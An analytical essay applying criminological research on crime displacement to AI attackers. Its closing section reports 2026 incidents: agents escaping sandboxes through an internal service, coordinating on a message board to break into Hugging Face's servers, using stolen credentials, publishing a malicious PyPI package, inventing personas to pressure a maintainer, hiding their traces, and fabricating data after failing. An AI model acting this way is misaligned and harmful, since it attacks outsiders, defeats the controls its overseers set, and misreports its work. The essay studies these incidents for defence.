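# Whether the limits on human offender displacement would bind an AI attacker

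## What crime displacement is and what it assumes about offenders

Crime displacement occurs when an offender who is prevented from committing a crime changes the place, time, target, method or type of crime instead of giving up. For example, if a shop locks up its razor blades, the thief may go to the shop next door. Displacement matters for prevention because if every blocked crime came back in another form, locks, cameras and patrols would only change who the victims were. Criminologists have studied the question since the 1970s, mostly by tracking burglary, robbery and car theft around places that the police or the owners had made harder to rob. They found that blocked offenders move on less often than most people expect. Their usual explanations are that searching takes effort, unfamiliar places deter offenders, most offenders have narrow skills, they fear arrest, and they seldom know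 which other targets are protected.

These are all facts about people. An AI system that breaks into computers or defrauds victims, choosing each step as it goes, may share some of these limits and lack others. A defence that makes a burglar give up might therefore send such an attacker straight to the next target, and whether it does could depend on which limit the defence relies on.

### The forms of displacement

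*Displacement*, Hesseling's 1994 review of 55 studies for the Dutch Ministry of Justice, lists five forms of displacement from a 1976 article by the criminologist Thomas Reppetto. In 1990, Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth, in which a new offender replaces one who has gone. The examples below come from Hesseling's review, except the last, which is invented.

| Form | What changes | Example |
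|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The place | Four London Underground stations got cameras, and some theft and robbery moved to stations without them. |
| Temporal | The time | A campaign in Plymouth urged drivers to lock their cars, and some car crime moved to the early hours. |
| Target | The kind of target | New cars in England had steering locks from 1971, and thieves turned to older cars. |
| Tactical | The method | London post offices put up security screens, and robbers began making firearms threats at the screen. |
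| Offence | The type of crime | A Dutch city cut theft from cars, and some offenders went over to stealing bicycles, shoplifting and picking pockets. |
| Perpetrator | The offender | Police arrest a drug dealer, and another dealer takes over his customers. |

Offenders can combine different forms of displacement. Hesseling gives the example of a burglar who responds to one obstacle by moving to a different neighbourhood, working at a different hour and using new tactics.

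The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police forces, does not count the sixth form as displacement. It keeps that word for changes that offenders make so that they themselves can carry on, and calls the sixth form offender replacement. The distinction is sensible for people, since two burglars are plainly different offenders, but it is less clear for software. An operator can run many copies of an AI model at once, called instances, and can start a new one after losing another. Whether the new instance is the same offender is hard to say and probably not worth settling, so the wider definition with all six forms is more useful here.

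It is also hard to decide when an offender has been displaced. Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* (1995), points out that Bennett and Wright, who interviewed imprisoned burglars in the 1980s, counted a man as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day. The broadest definition would count any crime he ever commits afterwards. Displacement also depends on motive. A burglar who fails at one house and later robs a shop because it looked like a better prospect has not, strictly, been displaced, though the crime figures would look the same. Barnes concludes that displacement can seem impossible, inevitable or anything in between, depending on the definition a researcher picks. The meaning of desistance, the alternative to displacement, varies in the same way, since an offender who gives up after being blocked may do so for the day or for good.

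Displacement can also leave the public better off. Barr and Pease called it benign when the new pattern of crime does less harm than the old one or spreads the harm more fairly, and malign when it makes matters worse. *Anticipated Consequences*, a British Home Office paper by Hamilton-Smith, gives a benign case from Burnley, where criminal damage rose during a project against burglary. He guessed that burglars who could no longer get into the houses caused part of the rise. Hesseling reports a malign case in which German banks tightened their security and some robbers turned to drugstores and other businesses, where they used more violence, perhaps because shopkeepers defending their own property resist more.

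Precautions can also reduce crime against targets they don't cover. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), named this effect diffusion of benefits and treated it as the reverse of displacement. Offenders who are unsure how far a measure reaches tend to overestimate its reach. An electronics retailer in New Jersey, for instance, began counting its camcorders and video recorders every day to stop employees from stealing them. Those thefts stopped, and according to Hesseling, thefts of car stereos and portable disc players, which were not counted daily, also fell.

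### From the driven offender to the choosing one

The belief that blocked crime must reappear depends on assumptions about offenders. *Displacement*, an encyclopedia entry (Andresen, 2010), draws on the criminologist Steven Lab to set them out. The first is that offenders need to commit a certain amount of crime, much as a diabetic needs a certain amount of insulin whatever the price. Economists call such demand inelastic. For all of the blocked crime to come back, offenders must also be willing to change their place, hours, methods and targets, they must respond rationally to the obstacle, and other targets must be available. The response matters because an offender who ignores the obstacle will carry on as before.

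Andresen disputes nearly all of these assumptions. If offenders often act on opportunities they had not planned for, the amount of crime they commit cannot be fixed in advance. Their mobility is limited because people offend mostly in the places they already frequent and along the routes between them. Their time can be limited too, since a schoolboy who loses his opportunities between three and six in the afternoon has few other hours to use. Other targets exist, but offenders take the easy ones first, and the rest offer less reward for the risk. The theory also needs offenders to be rational, which implies that some may quit. If a burglar moves because the risks went up, then high enough risks or low enough rewards should make him stop.

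Barnes looked for defenders of the strong, "traditional" view in the literature of the time and found it almost only in the work of writers who stated it in order to refute it. He adds that some practitioners did use it to argue against concentrating police work on particular places. The strong version is therefore partly a straw man, but it is still a useful limiting case, and this report returns to it below in a form that its critics did not have in mind.

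Criminologists now mostly start from the rational choice perspective, in which offenders weigh effort, risk and reward. *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) applied it to when offenders switch crimes. Its central concept is choice-structuring properties, the features that make a crime possible and attractive for one person and not for another, such as the skills, tools and accomplices it takes, the likely payoff and the danger. A blocked offender looks for something with similar properties. Hamilton-Smith illustrates this with stolen cars. Joyriders and thieves who want parts prefer different models, so better locks on a model joyriders favour should shift thefts to other models they like, and hardly at all to those worth stripping.

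"Rational" has a weak meaning here. Hamilton-Smith describes burglars who seldom plan in detail, take chances they notice in passing, and judge houses by rules of thumb learned from experience. They have limited information and decide quickly. The perspective does claim that their decisions respond to circumstances. Looking back on the debate, Clarke wrote that if opportunity is a cause of crime, removing it should reduce crime without displacing it, but if opportunity determines only when and where crime happens, removing it moves the crime elsewhere.

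Drug addicts ought to be the best case for the older view that demand for crime is fixed, since their need for money seems especially inflexible. Hesseling cites a study by Cromwell and colleagues of 30 active burglars who were addicted, many of whom had dropped a planned burglary because of a dog, an alarm or a neighbour at the window. Sometimes they found another house. Just as often they borrowed money, sold something of their own, or went shoplifting. Shoplifting is a fairly benign form of displacement, but those who borrowed money or sold their belongings had replaced the burglary with something legal, which the older view can't explain. None of the 55 studies in Hesseling's review reported that all of the blocked crime had been displaced.

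### When a blocked offender gains by switching

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* says that offenders displace only when the reward of the new crime is worth its risk and effort. A casual shoplifter, for example, will not travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security. Five limits recur in the literature to explain why the new crime so often fails this test: effort, familiarity, skill, fear and uncertainty. Effort is the time and trouble of finding another target and making another attempt. Familiarity is knowledge of particular places and targets, and Eck's hypothesis of familiarity decay holds that displacement grows less likely the further a target is from what the offender knows. Skill is the ability to commit one kind of crime and not another. The fear is of being caught and punished, and the uncertainty is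 about which of the remaining targets are protected. The guide also mentions that established drug dealers keep newcomers off their turf, a limit that does not depend on the newcomer's own abilities.

An inequality makes it easier to see how the limits add up. The criminologists cited above did not write it down; it is this text's own formalisation of their reasoning. A blocked attacker tries an alternative if

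**chance of success × reward > search cost + learning cost + attempt cost + (chance of detection × loss if detected)**

We call this the switching condition. The left side is the attacker's expected gain. On the right are the search cost of finding the new target, the learning cost of getting to know an unfamiliar place or method, the attempt cost of carrying out the attempt once, and the expected punishment. Effort is therefore part of the search and attempt costs, familiarity and skill affect the learning cost, and fear is reflected in the expected punishment, while uncertainty mainly affects the chance of success. All these quantities are the attacker's own estimates, which can be badly wrong.

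A hypothetical burglar has worked one housing estate for years. When the residents fit better locks, he considers a row of offices across town. He gives himself a 0.3 chance of getting away with goods worth $1,000, so his expected gain is 0.3 × 1,000 = $300. He values the time and travel needed to find a suitable office at $100, the effort of learning how offices lock up and when the cleaners leave at $150, and the attempt itself at $20. He puts the chance of being caught at 0.05 and the damage to his life if caught at $4,000, which adds 0.05 × 4,000 = $200. The total is 100 + 150 + 20 + 200 = $470, which is more than his expected gain, so he gives up.

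The burglar falls short by 170, which is more than his entire search cost, although no single item on the list looks extravagant. Ordinary obstacles can therefore stop a man who fully intends to steal something. The condition sets the value of giving up at zero, although a burglar who can borrow from his brother has a better alternative than that. It also covers only one attempt, so it leaves out anything he learns from a failure that would lower the cost of the next try. Real burglars do not add up sums, but the inequality separates the limits so that changing one shows what it was contributing.

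### Three kinds of AI attacker

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, asks whether theories of human crime will suffice for crimes that arise among autonomous AI agents. The theories he examines explain crime as something people learn from one another. He thinks they may need considerable adaptation, since machines have no guilt or empathy and could imitate each other far faster and more widely than people do. Rational choice theory looks easier to apply to AI, because the switching condition requires only disincentives, probabilities and something that functions as a reward, not a conscience or friends. However, the values these take for human offenders may not apply to an AI.

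An AI attacker here is an AI system that chooses and carries out the steps of an attack itself, whoever set its goal. But who set the goal determines whose reward and whose loss belong in the inequality.

A human-operated agent is one that a person directs at victims for profit. The software does the searching, learning and repeated attempts, but the person risks prison. It is quite possible that effort hardly limits these attacks while fear of arrest limits them much as before, since there is still someone to arrest. Campedelli's "maliciously aligned" systems, which carry out a criminal purpose that people gave them, are of this kind.

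A task-driven agent has a permitted task and attacks outsiders in order to complete it. Suppose a company tells an agent to repair a program, and the agent breaks into another firm's server to get a missing file. Nobody wanted a crime or stands to profit from one. The agent's reward is finishing the task, so the discarded view of offenders as driven to crime may be worth reconsidering here. An addicted burglar can borrow money instead, but an agent whose task has no honest solution has no substitute for finishing it, so its demand might be close to inelastic. However, an agent can desist by stopping and reporting that it could not do the task, and developers can train it to do so. This kind of agent overlaps with Campedelli's other category, deviance that emerges without anyone planning it, though he is concerned with interactions between agents, and here a single agent with a single task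 would be enough.

A self-directed agent, which is hypothetical, would pursue its own aims with no person in charge. Its loss if detected could be enormous if being shut down ended all pursuit of those aims, or almost nothing if other instances carried on with them. Criminologists have no such offender to interview and security teams have no such case to study, so claims about this kind have to come from reasoning about the terms of the condition, and they deserve less confidence than claims about the other two.

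## How much crime moves when human offenders are blocked

Studies of crime prevention projects usually find that little of the blocked crime moves elsewhere, and many find no movement at all. In most of these studies, researchers count crimes before and after the project in the protected area, in a ring of streets around it, and in a similar area further away, which they use to estimate what would have happened without the project. If crime drops in the protected area and rises in the ring, they infer displacement. If it also drops in the ring, and by more than in the comparison area, they infer diffusion of benefits.

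### Counting the studies

Eck reviewed 33 studies in 1993. According to Barnes, 18 showed no sign of displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that only three showed a substantial amount. A year later, Hesseling reviewed 55 studies and got a similar result. Of these, 22 found no displacement, including six that found diffusion instead. The other 33 found some displacement, mostly on a small scale. However, Hesseling relied on the researchers' own conclusions about whether displacement had occurred, and few of them had tried to estimate how much.

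In 2009, Guerette and Bowers published a larger review of 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures such as locks, cameras and lighting that make a particular crime harder or riskier. Many evaluators tested for displacement in several ways, so the review covers 572 tests. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the results for each form of displacement.

| Form | Tests | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
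|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Criminologists often cite the bottom row to show that diffusion is as common as displacement, which is true overall only because almost half of the tests were spatial. In the other 300 tests, researchers found displacement 84 times and diffusion 52 times. So a prevention project seems more likely to help the next street than to harm it, but there is more reason to worry about offenders who stay where they are and change their hours, targets or type of crime. The percentages also depend on which changes researchers chose to test for. Researchers who test for a change of hours probably have a reason to expect one, which may be why the 31 temporal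 tests have the highest rate of displacement.

### Measuring how much moved

These counts don't show how much crime moved. In 2003, Bowers and Johnson proposed a measure that does, the weighted displacement quotient. It divides the change in the ring by the change in the protected area, after adjusting both for the trend in the comparison area:

**quotient = (R₂/C₂ − R₁/C₁) ÷ (P₂/C₂ − P₁/C₁)**

P, R and C are the numbers of crimes in the protected area, the ring and the comparison area, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the project.

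Suppose that burglaries fall from 200 to 90 in the protected area, rise from 100 to 108 in the ring, and fall from 1,000 to 900 in the comparison area. Divided by the comparison area's burglaries, the protected area's figure falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the ring's rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The quotient is therefore 0.02 ÷ −0.10 = −0.2, so about two burglaries reappeared in the ring for every ten the project prevented. The raw counts give the same result, because if both areas had followed the comparison area's trend, the protected area would have had 180 burglaries and the ring 90, so the project prevented 90 and the ring gained 18.

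A quotient of −1 means that the ring gained as much crime as the protected area lost, and a positive quotient means diffusion. The measure makes sense only if crime in the protected area fell relative to the comparison area. The quotient also depends on the ring's width. A ring that is too narrow may miss the displaced burglaries, and in one that is too wide, 18 extra burglaries are hard to tell from ordinary variation.

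Guerette and Bowers had enough data to calculate the quotient for 13 studies. Any displacement they found was partial, so the projects still reduced crime overall.

Bowers and colleagues' 2011 review covered a different kind of project, in which police focused patrols, crackdowns or other efforts on small areas. Sixteen evaluations had usable figures. Here too, crime generally fell in the targeted areas, and the surrounding streets were at least as likely to benefit as to suffer. Those streets were most likely to benefit in the evaluations with the strongest designs, including randomised trials, so poor research methods probably don't explain the result. But the reviews share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

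### Jersey City

Most evaluators mainly wanted to know whether a project worked, and looked for displacement as an afterthought. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2004), in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, designed a study to measure displacement. They studied two places in Jersey City, New Jersey: an area of street prostitution around Cornelison Avenue, and an area of drug dealing and violence around Storms Avenue. To make any displacement visible, they looked for crimes that people commit for money, in places without surrounding physical barriers. They dropped a third site, chosen for burglary, because the police did not carry out the plan there consistently.

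The police effort was intense. In the prostitution area, two officers worked full time, female officers posed as prostitutes in seven operations to arrest clients, and workers fenced off a patch of woodland. Community groups offered the women drug treatment and other help. In the drug area, nine narcotics officers took over streets that previously had two officers, and prosecutors fast-tracked the cases of 21 repeat violent offenders. The researchers marked out an inner and an outer ring around each site, and neither ring got extra policing. Project officers had to justify any arrest they made in the rings.

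For *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010), trained observers made more than 6,000 20-minute visits to individual blocks and recorded what they saw. Prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70 percent in the first month, from about three incidents per visit to one. In the two rings around it, prostitution fell by between 38 and 64 percent after adjustment for the citywide trend, and most of these falls were statistically significant. Drug activity in the other target area fell by 55 percent in the first month. It also fell in the rings there, by between 33 and 80 percent, but these falls were not statistically significant because the rings had seen little drug activity to begin with.

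The researchers also interviewed 98 people arrested in the target areas, and an ethnographer talked to women working around Cornelison Avenue. Only three of the prostitutes (about 10 percent) and six of the drug arrestees (about 12 percent) said they had moved elsewhere. Most lived close to where they worked. One woman said that in an area she knew, she could always find someone to help her if she got into trouble. Some prostitutes thought another prostitution area in the city was "too fast" for them. The drug sellers were afraid of other sellers, and one said of dealing away from home, "That's how people get themselves killed." Sellers and prostitutes also had regular customers who might not follow them.

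More of them, six prostitutes (19 percent) and 13 drug arrestees (25 percent), reported changing how they worked. Some of the women had clients phone them and pick them up at home, which kept them off the street. Several worked late at night, when they thought the police had gone home, and one switched to the early morning to catch men on their way to work. Only one tried another type of crime. She started selling drugs, used them herself, and ended up in conflict with her supplier. Weisburd and colleagues argue that the new methods probably still reduced total crime, since arranging appointments takes more effort than waiting on a corner.

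The interviews probably understate how many people moved. The police had arrested all of the interviewees in the target areas, so anyone who had left was less likely to be among them. The ethnographer did find more movement, some of it to places beyond the outer ring. The researchers also counted more discarded condoms and needles in the outer ring of the prostitution site. A few people seem to have scattered, too thinly to create a new centre of prostitution anywhere.

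Another, less encouraging explanation for the drop in the rings is that the crackdown may have removed offenders rather than deterred them. Many of the people involved in crime at the two sites were off the streets for much of the period, and Weisburd and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that some of them had also been offending in the rings. A crackdown that removes offenders will reduce crime wherever they used to offend, even if it deters no one who is still free.

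### What blocked offenders say they do

Changes in crime rates cannot show what a particular person did after a failed attempt. Bennett and Wright interviewed 128 imprisoned burglars, and nearly half said they had always been able to complete their burglaries. Hesseling reports that 43 percent of the rest said they committed the burglary somewhere else, 41 percent said they gave up, and 16 percent said it depended on the circumstances. Some took a failed attempt as a sign of bad luck and did nothing more that day.

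Dutch burglars were more persistent in a 1991 study that Hesseling also describes. Of those who had failed to get into a house, 72 percent said they chose another target. Asked what they would do if they could not complete a burglary, only 4 percent said they would give up crime altogether. Bennett and Wright's narrow same-day definition of displacement may partly explain the gap between the two studies.

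Neither figure applies to offenders in general. Prisoners are likely to be more committed to crime than people who steal occasionally, and Barnes doubts that answers to hypothetical questions reliably predict what burglars do when faced with a real opportunity. He also notes that older and more experienced offenders tend to be overrepresented in such interviews.

Two projects in London show that displacement can depend on how committed the offenders are. In Finsbury Park, the police stepped up patrols and the council closed roads to stop men from cruising for prostitutes. Street prostitution almost disappeared, with little sign that it had moved. Many of the women had been coming in by train for the day, and they stopped. A similar project elsewhere in London displaced prostitution to other places and, to some extent, other hours. According to Hesseling, the women there were much more committed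 to the work.

### Evidence of larger displacement

Some measures moved a lot of crime. Steering locks on new English cars almost doubled the risk of theft for older ones, and researchers who studied the change concluded that this had offset the benefit. In 1969, New York buses began to accept only exact fares, so drivers no longer carried cash for change. Bus robberies fell by 98 percent, while growth in subway robberies rose from 46 percent a year to 92 percent. More recently, much payment card fraud moved to online purchases after banks introduced chip cards. In all three cases, offenders had an alternative close at hand that offered a similar reward and required them to learn little or nothing new.

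*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021) describes one of the largest policing experiments ever run. In 2016, Blattman and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá to randomly assign 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both, or neither. Crime on the treated streets fell modestly, with a wide margin of error, and some crime, mainly property crime, appeared to move to nearby streets. Across all streets, they could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than about 2 to 3 percent, though they found some evidence that murders and rapes fell.

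The rational choice perspective would predict this difference between property crime and violence. A thief who wants a phone can look for one around the corner, but two men who get into a fight outside a bar were not looking for a place to fight. The trial covered only one city, Bogotá, and the patrols there did not prevent much crime. But it was randomised and included far more streets than most of the studies in the reviews, so it should make us less confident that crackdowns on property crime usually reduce crime nearby too.

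### What the offline studies could have missed

The reviews may also understate displacement because of how researchers study it. Barnes points out that most evaluations cover so few crimes that a real shift may be statistically indistinguishable from chance. Researchers are also more likely to evaluate and publish successful projects than failures, and most researchers check only one or two forms of displacement. In the review by Guerette and Bowers, 9 percent of the tests concerned changes of method and 5 percent changes of time.

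Evaluations can also miss displacement that is distant or delayed. Evaluators nearly always look in the streets next to the project, because they expect offenders to go there. They would miss a burglar who starts working near his sister's house on the other side of town. They also tend to stop counting fairly soon, although offenders may need months to find a new method. When New York more than doubled its subway police in 1965, with the extra officers on duty at night, robberies fell during the day as well. Hesseling recounts that this effect wore off after about eight months, so an evaluator who stopped after six would have wrongly concluded that it lasted.

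Some displaced crime never appears in the statistics. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing mentions shoplifting, which shops seldom report, and internet fraud, which is hard to detect. If a street robber took up online fraud, his local police would probably record fewer robberies but not the fraud.

People can also see displacement where there is none. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters* describes a crackdown on a street-corner marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia. Some police officials thought the dealers had moved to a nearby corner. Other officers looked more closely and found that the dealers there sold heroin, that none of them came from the marijuana market, and that their market was older than the one the police had closed.

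It seems much more likely that offline displacement is usually partial than that it is usually total. Barr and Pease argued that no study could ever prove that displacement was less than total, because there is always some other place or crime that nobody checked. Strictly speaking they are right, but for total displacement to be the rule, crime would have had to move somewhere unmeasured in study after study. The studies don't settle whether a typical project displaces 5 percent of the crime it prevents or 30 percent.

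### Offenders who don't have to travel

Online offenders should be able to move more easily, since every website is equally close. Researchers can also track them better, because websites and payment systems keep records. The best evidence comes from cases where police or others shut down a website that offenders relied on.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) studied 24 closures of dark-web markets between 2013 and 2019. These markets are hidden websites where people buy and sell drugs, stolen card details and other illegal goods, mostly for Bitcoin. Police raids closed some of them, but more closed because their administrators stole the users' money. Bitcoin transactions are public, so the researchers could trace what users did next. Total trade across all markets recovered within nine days on average, and within three days in half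 the cases. Five days after a closure, the number of users trading on another market was equal to 85 percent of the number of regular users who would normally have returned to the closed one.

When a market closed, on average about two thirds of the users who switched went to the same market, usually one of the largest or one that already shared many users with the closed market. After the police took down AlphaBay, then the biggest market, in July 2017, many of its users went to a rival, Hansa, which the Dutch police were secretly running. When the police closed Hansa too, users seem to have moved again. *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019) reports that forum discussion of a third market, Dream Market, peaked a week later.

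Not all users moved to another market. The median user who did had traded about $3,900 in total, ten times as much as the median user who did not. Trade could therefore recover quickly even though many casual customers disappeared. Few users went to the Russian-language market, although it was often among the biggest by volume. ElBahrawy and colleagues think language and geography kept them away.

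Services that sell denial-of-service attacks recovered more slowly. These attacks flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers pay a few dollars a month and need no technical skill. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 of the sites that sell them. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that many alternatives remained online, and that the number of such sites among the million most popular websites had been growing.

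The police tried again on a larger scale four years later. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) combines records of attacks with data on visits to the seized sites. In December 2022, the police seized 48 services, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five of the seized services came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 never returned. In May 2023, the police seized 11 services, nine of which they had already seized in December, and all 11 came back. After registering a new address, owners typically took eight hours to get a service back online in the first round and two hours in the second.

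The customers were less loyal, and the services that came back after the first round had 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old sites. But attacks worldwide, which had fallen by 20 to 40 percent, were back to normal within about six weeks. The second round had hardly any measurable effect. Some of the initial fall may not have been due to the police, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

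Vu and colleagues cannot tell exactly how attacks recovered while the old services stayed quiet. New services may have taken over the customers, or customers may have found other ways to attack. The two largest services survived both rounds but did not grow much after the first, and most of the recovery came from small new ones. Some of this is perpetrator displacement, in which new sellers replace those who quit. This makes no difference to the victims, but it means that a rapid recovery in crime does not prove that the original offenders all adapted.

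The most recent case concerns sexual deepfakes, fake explicit images of real people made without their consent. In late April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to criminalise publishing them. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for such images, shut down after a service provider dropped it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. For each site, it used activity in other categories of pornography to estimate how many deepfakes users would have posted without the bill and the shutdown. The actual numbers of posts and requests were higher on all three sites, and the increase lasted.

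This is weaker evidence of displacement than the Bitcoin data, because Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not follow individual users between sites. On one of the three sites, the increase began before the shutdown. Better image generators might have increased the number of deepfakes anyway, and other kinds of pornography would not be a good guide to that increase. The study does show fairly clearly that the bill and the closure together did not reduce activity on the remaining sites.

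### Which limit held offline offenders back

Online offenders moved within days, and those who did the most business were the most likely to move. The switching condition may explain this, because a drug buyer whose market closes can get the same reward elsewhere with almost no searching or learning. He can find another market by reading a forum, and it works much like the last.

If the hypothetical burglar in the first section also had no search or learning costs, his total would fall from $470 to $220, less than the $300 he expected to gain. He would go ahead, even though his chance of being caught and his fear of prison had not changed. The people in Jersey City described similar obstacles to moving. They knew their area, had customers there and feared rivals elsewhere. These obstacles hardly exist for someone who switches websites.

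However, the online cases differ from the offline ones in other ways. Locks and patrols protect victims, whereas a takedown closes a place of business and leaves victims as exposed as before. The closest offline equivalent might be shutting a pub where burglars sell stolen goods, and the burglars might well find another pub. The risk of arrest is also lower online, at least for customers. Vu and colleagues note that the police usually go after the operators of attack services, partly because they believe most users are minors.

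So searching and learning may take less effort online, and offenders may be less afraid, but the takedown studies cannot fully separate these three factors. Some evidence suggests that fear still matters. From December 2017 to June 2018, the British police bought search advertisements warning people who looked for attack services that using them was a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. Some of the operators who quit after the 2022 seizures also seem to have been afraid, and one wrote that his income was too risky because more police action was coming.

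My best guess from this evidence is that offline offenders don't move elsewhere mainly because of the effort of finding other opportunities and learning to exploit them, but a direct test would be much more reliable.

Few users of English-language markets tried the big Russian one, which was as easy to reach as any other but harder for them to use. Fear of the police does not easily explain why so few did.

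## What AI agents did when a route was blocked

In 2026, AI agents in training or testing at several organisations attacked outsiders' computer systems. Most of the agents described below were task-driven, and nobody had told them to attack those systems. Criminologists have mostly had to learn what burglars do after a failed attempt by interviewing them in prison. With AI agents, developers usually keep a record of each action and of the reasoning the model writes out beforehand, so investigators can look up what an agent did in the minutes after an attempt failed.

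### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case began when OpenAI's agents lacked files they needed for their tasks. OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access, but the agents could install software from Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in early May that had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By the end of May, agents had also found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet.

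Heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory on 4 July. Over the next two days, OpenAI's security staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and started a fresh copy. This erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading the response did not yet understand what the board was. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed. Just after midnight on 8 July an agent got through, and by that afternoon agents were exchanging messages again, using a different method.

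The agents on the new board were not the ones that had lost the old one, so this differs from a gang that loses its meeting place and finds another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI, almost all from agents that started on 7 July or later. The agent that set up the main new board had decided that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same service, and left a request for help.

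The model itself survived from May and June. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the internet access existed, and the training had rewarded some of this behaviour. This is closer to perpetrator displacement than to an offender changing his method, except that the replacement agents had learned from their predecessors' experience without meeting them. Deleting an agent or its notes does not remove what its model learned in training.

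About 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag another way.

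OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Hundreds of them went looking for information about the grader because of an obstacle that did not exist. In terms of the switching condition, they attacked because they misjudged the chance of success, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents met real obstacles too. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from connecting directly to the internet, the agent connected through Artifactory instead. Another agent needed the owner's approval to access a Hugging Face dataset, so it asked the board whether anyone had a login. The next morning, an agent found working credentials that users had left exposed online. Others tried to open accounts, applied for access to private datasets, and looked for ways around Hugging Face's checks when it rejected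 them as bots.

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. Of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues counted as having already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent took part. That afternoon the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

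Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Most had already stopped by then, many at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Two of those still running found that their access was gone and decided to wait for it to return. A third posted on the board that its line of attack no longer worked. On the same day, other work on the board returned to Artifactory, and agents gained administrator access there. The effort as a whole therefore moved to another target, but the investigation did not establish whether any agent that lost access to Hugging Face moved with it.

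### Other blocks and next moves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It needed a maintainer's approval, so it invented several people to pressure a maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

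Taking a new identity would have been tactical displacement. The agent had already changed its method once, using an anonymity network to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. It also sent malicious files directly to people and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. These may have been responses to the refusal or parallel attempts.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) includes summaries of four incidents that Anthropic disclosed involving its own models. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same partner company. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to register an email account, which required a phone number. It tried to buy a number with someone else's payment credentials, and it looked for cryptocurrency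 to pay with. When both failed, it found a provider of disposable email addresses that PyPI, a public registry of software packages, had not blocked. It then published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 systems installed it.

The agents that Transluce, an independent research laboratory, traced through public web records were collecting data, not doing hacking exercises. On three occasions in May and June, they probed a data provider's website for weaknesses after an ordinary request had failed. In one case, a security service blocked a download from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent probed the site within minutes, then fetched the same file, which was public, from a server that the agency used for testing. In another case, an agent sent 12 probes to the website Data USA after a request failed only because the agent had written it incorrectly. None of the attempts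 to exploit a weakness succeeded. Transluce linked two of the three cases to OpenAI's agents.

One OpenAI model in training moved from unauthorised access to a different kind of offence, fabrication. Its task was to find earnings figures for certain counties. It tried disposable email addresses, searched for other people's leaked access keys, and logged in with one, but still could not get the data. It then made up nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart. An agent that fails at unauthorised access can usually still lie about having finished, which takes almost no searching or learning. Lying may therefore be the easiest form of displacement for a task-driven agent, and it makes the person who set the task the victim.

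Lemieux and Abouzeid include only one case from ordinary use. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting program, closed a code change that an agent had proposed, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's operator was anonymous at first but later came forward. Lemieux and Abouzeid have little confidence that the agent acted on its own.

### Agents that stopped or refused

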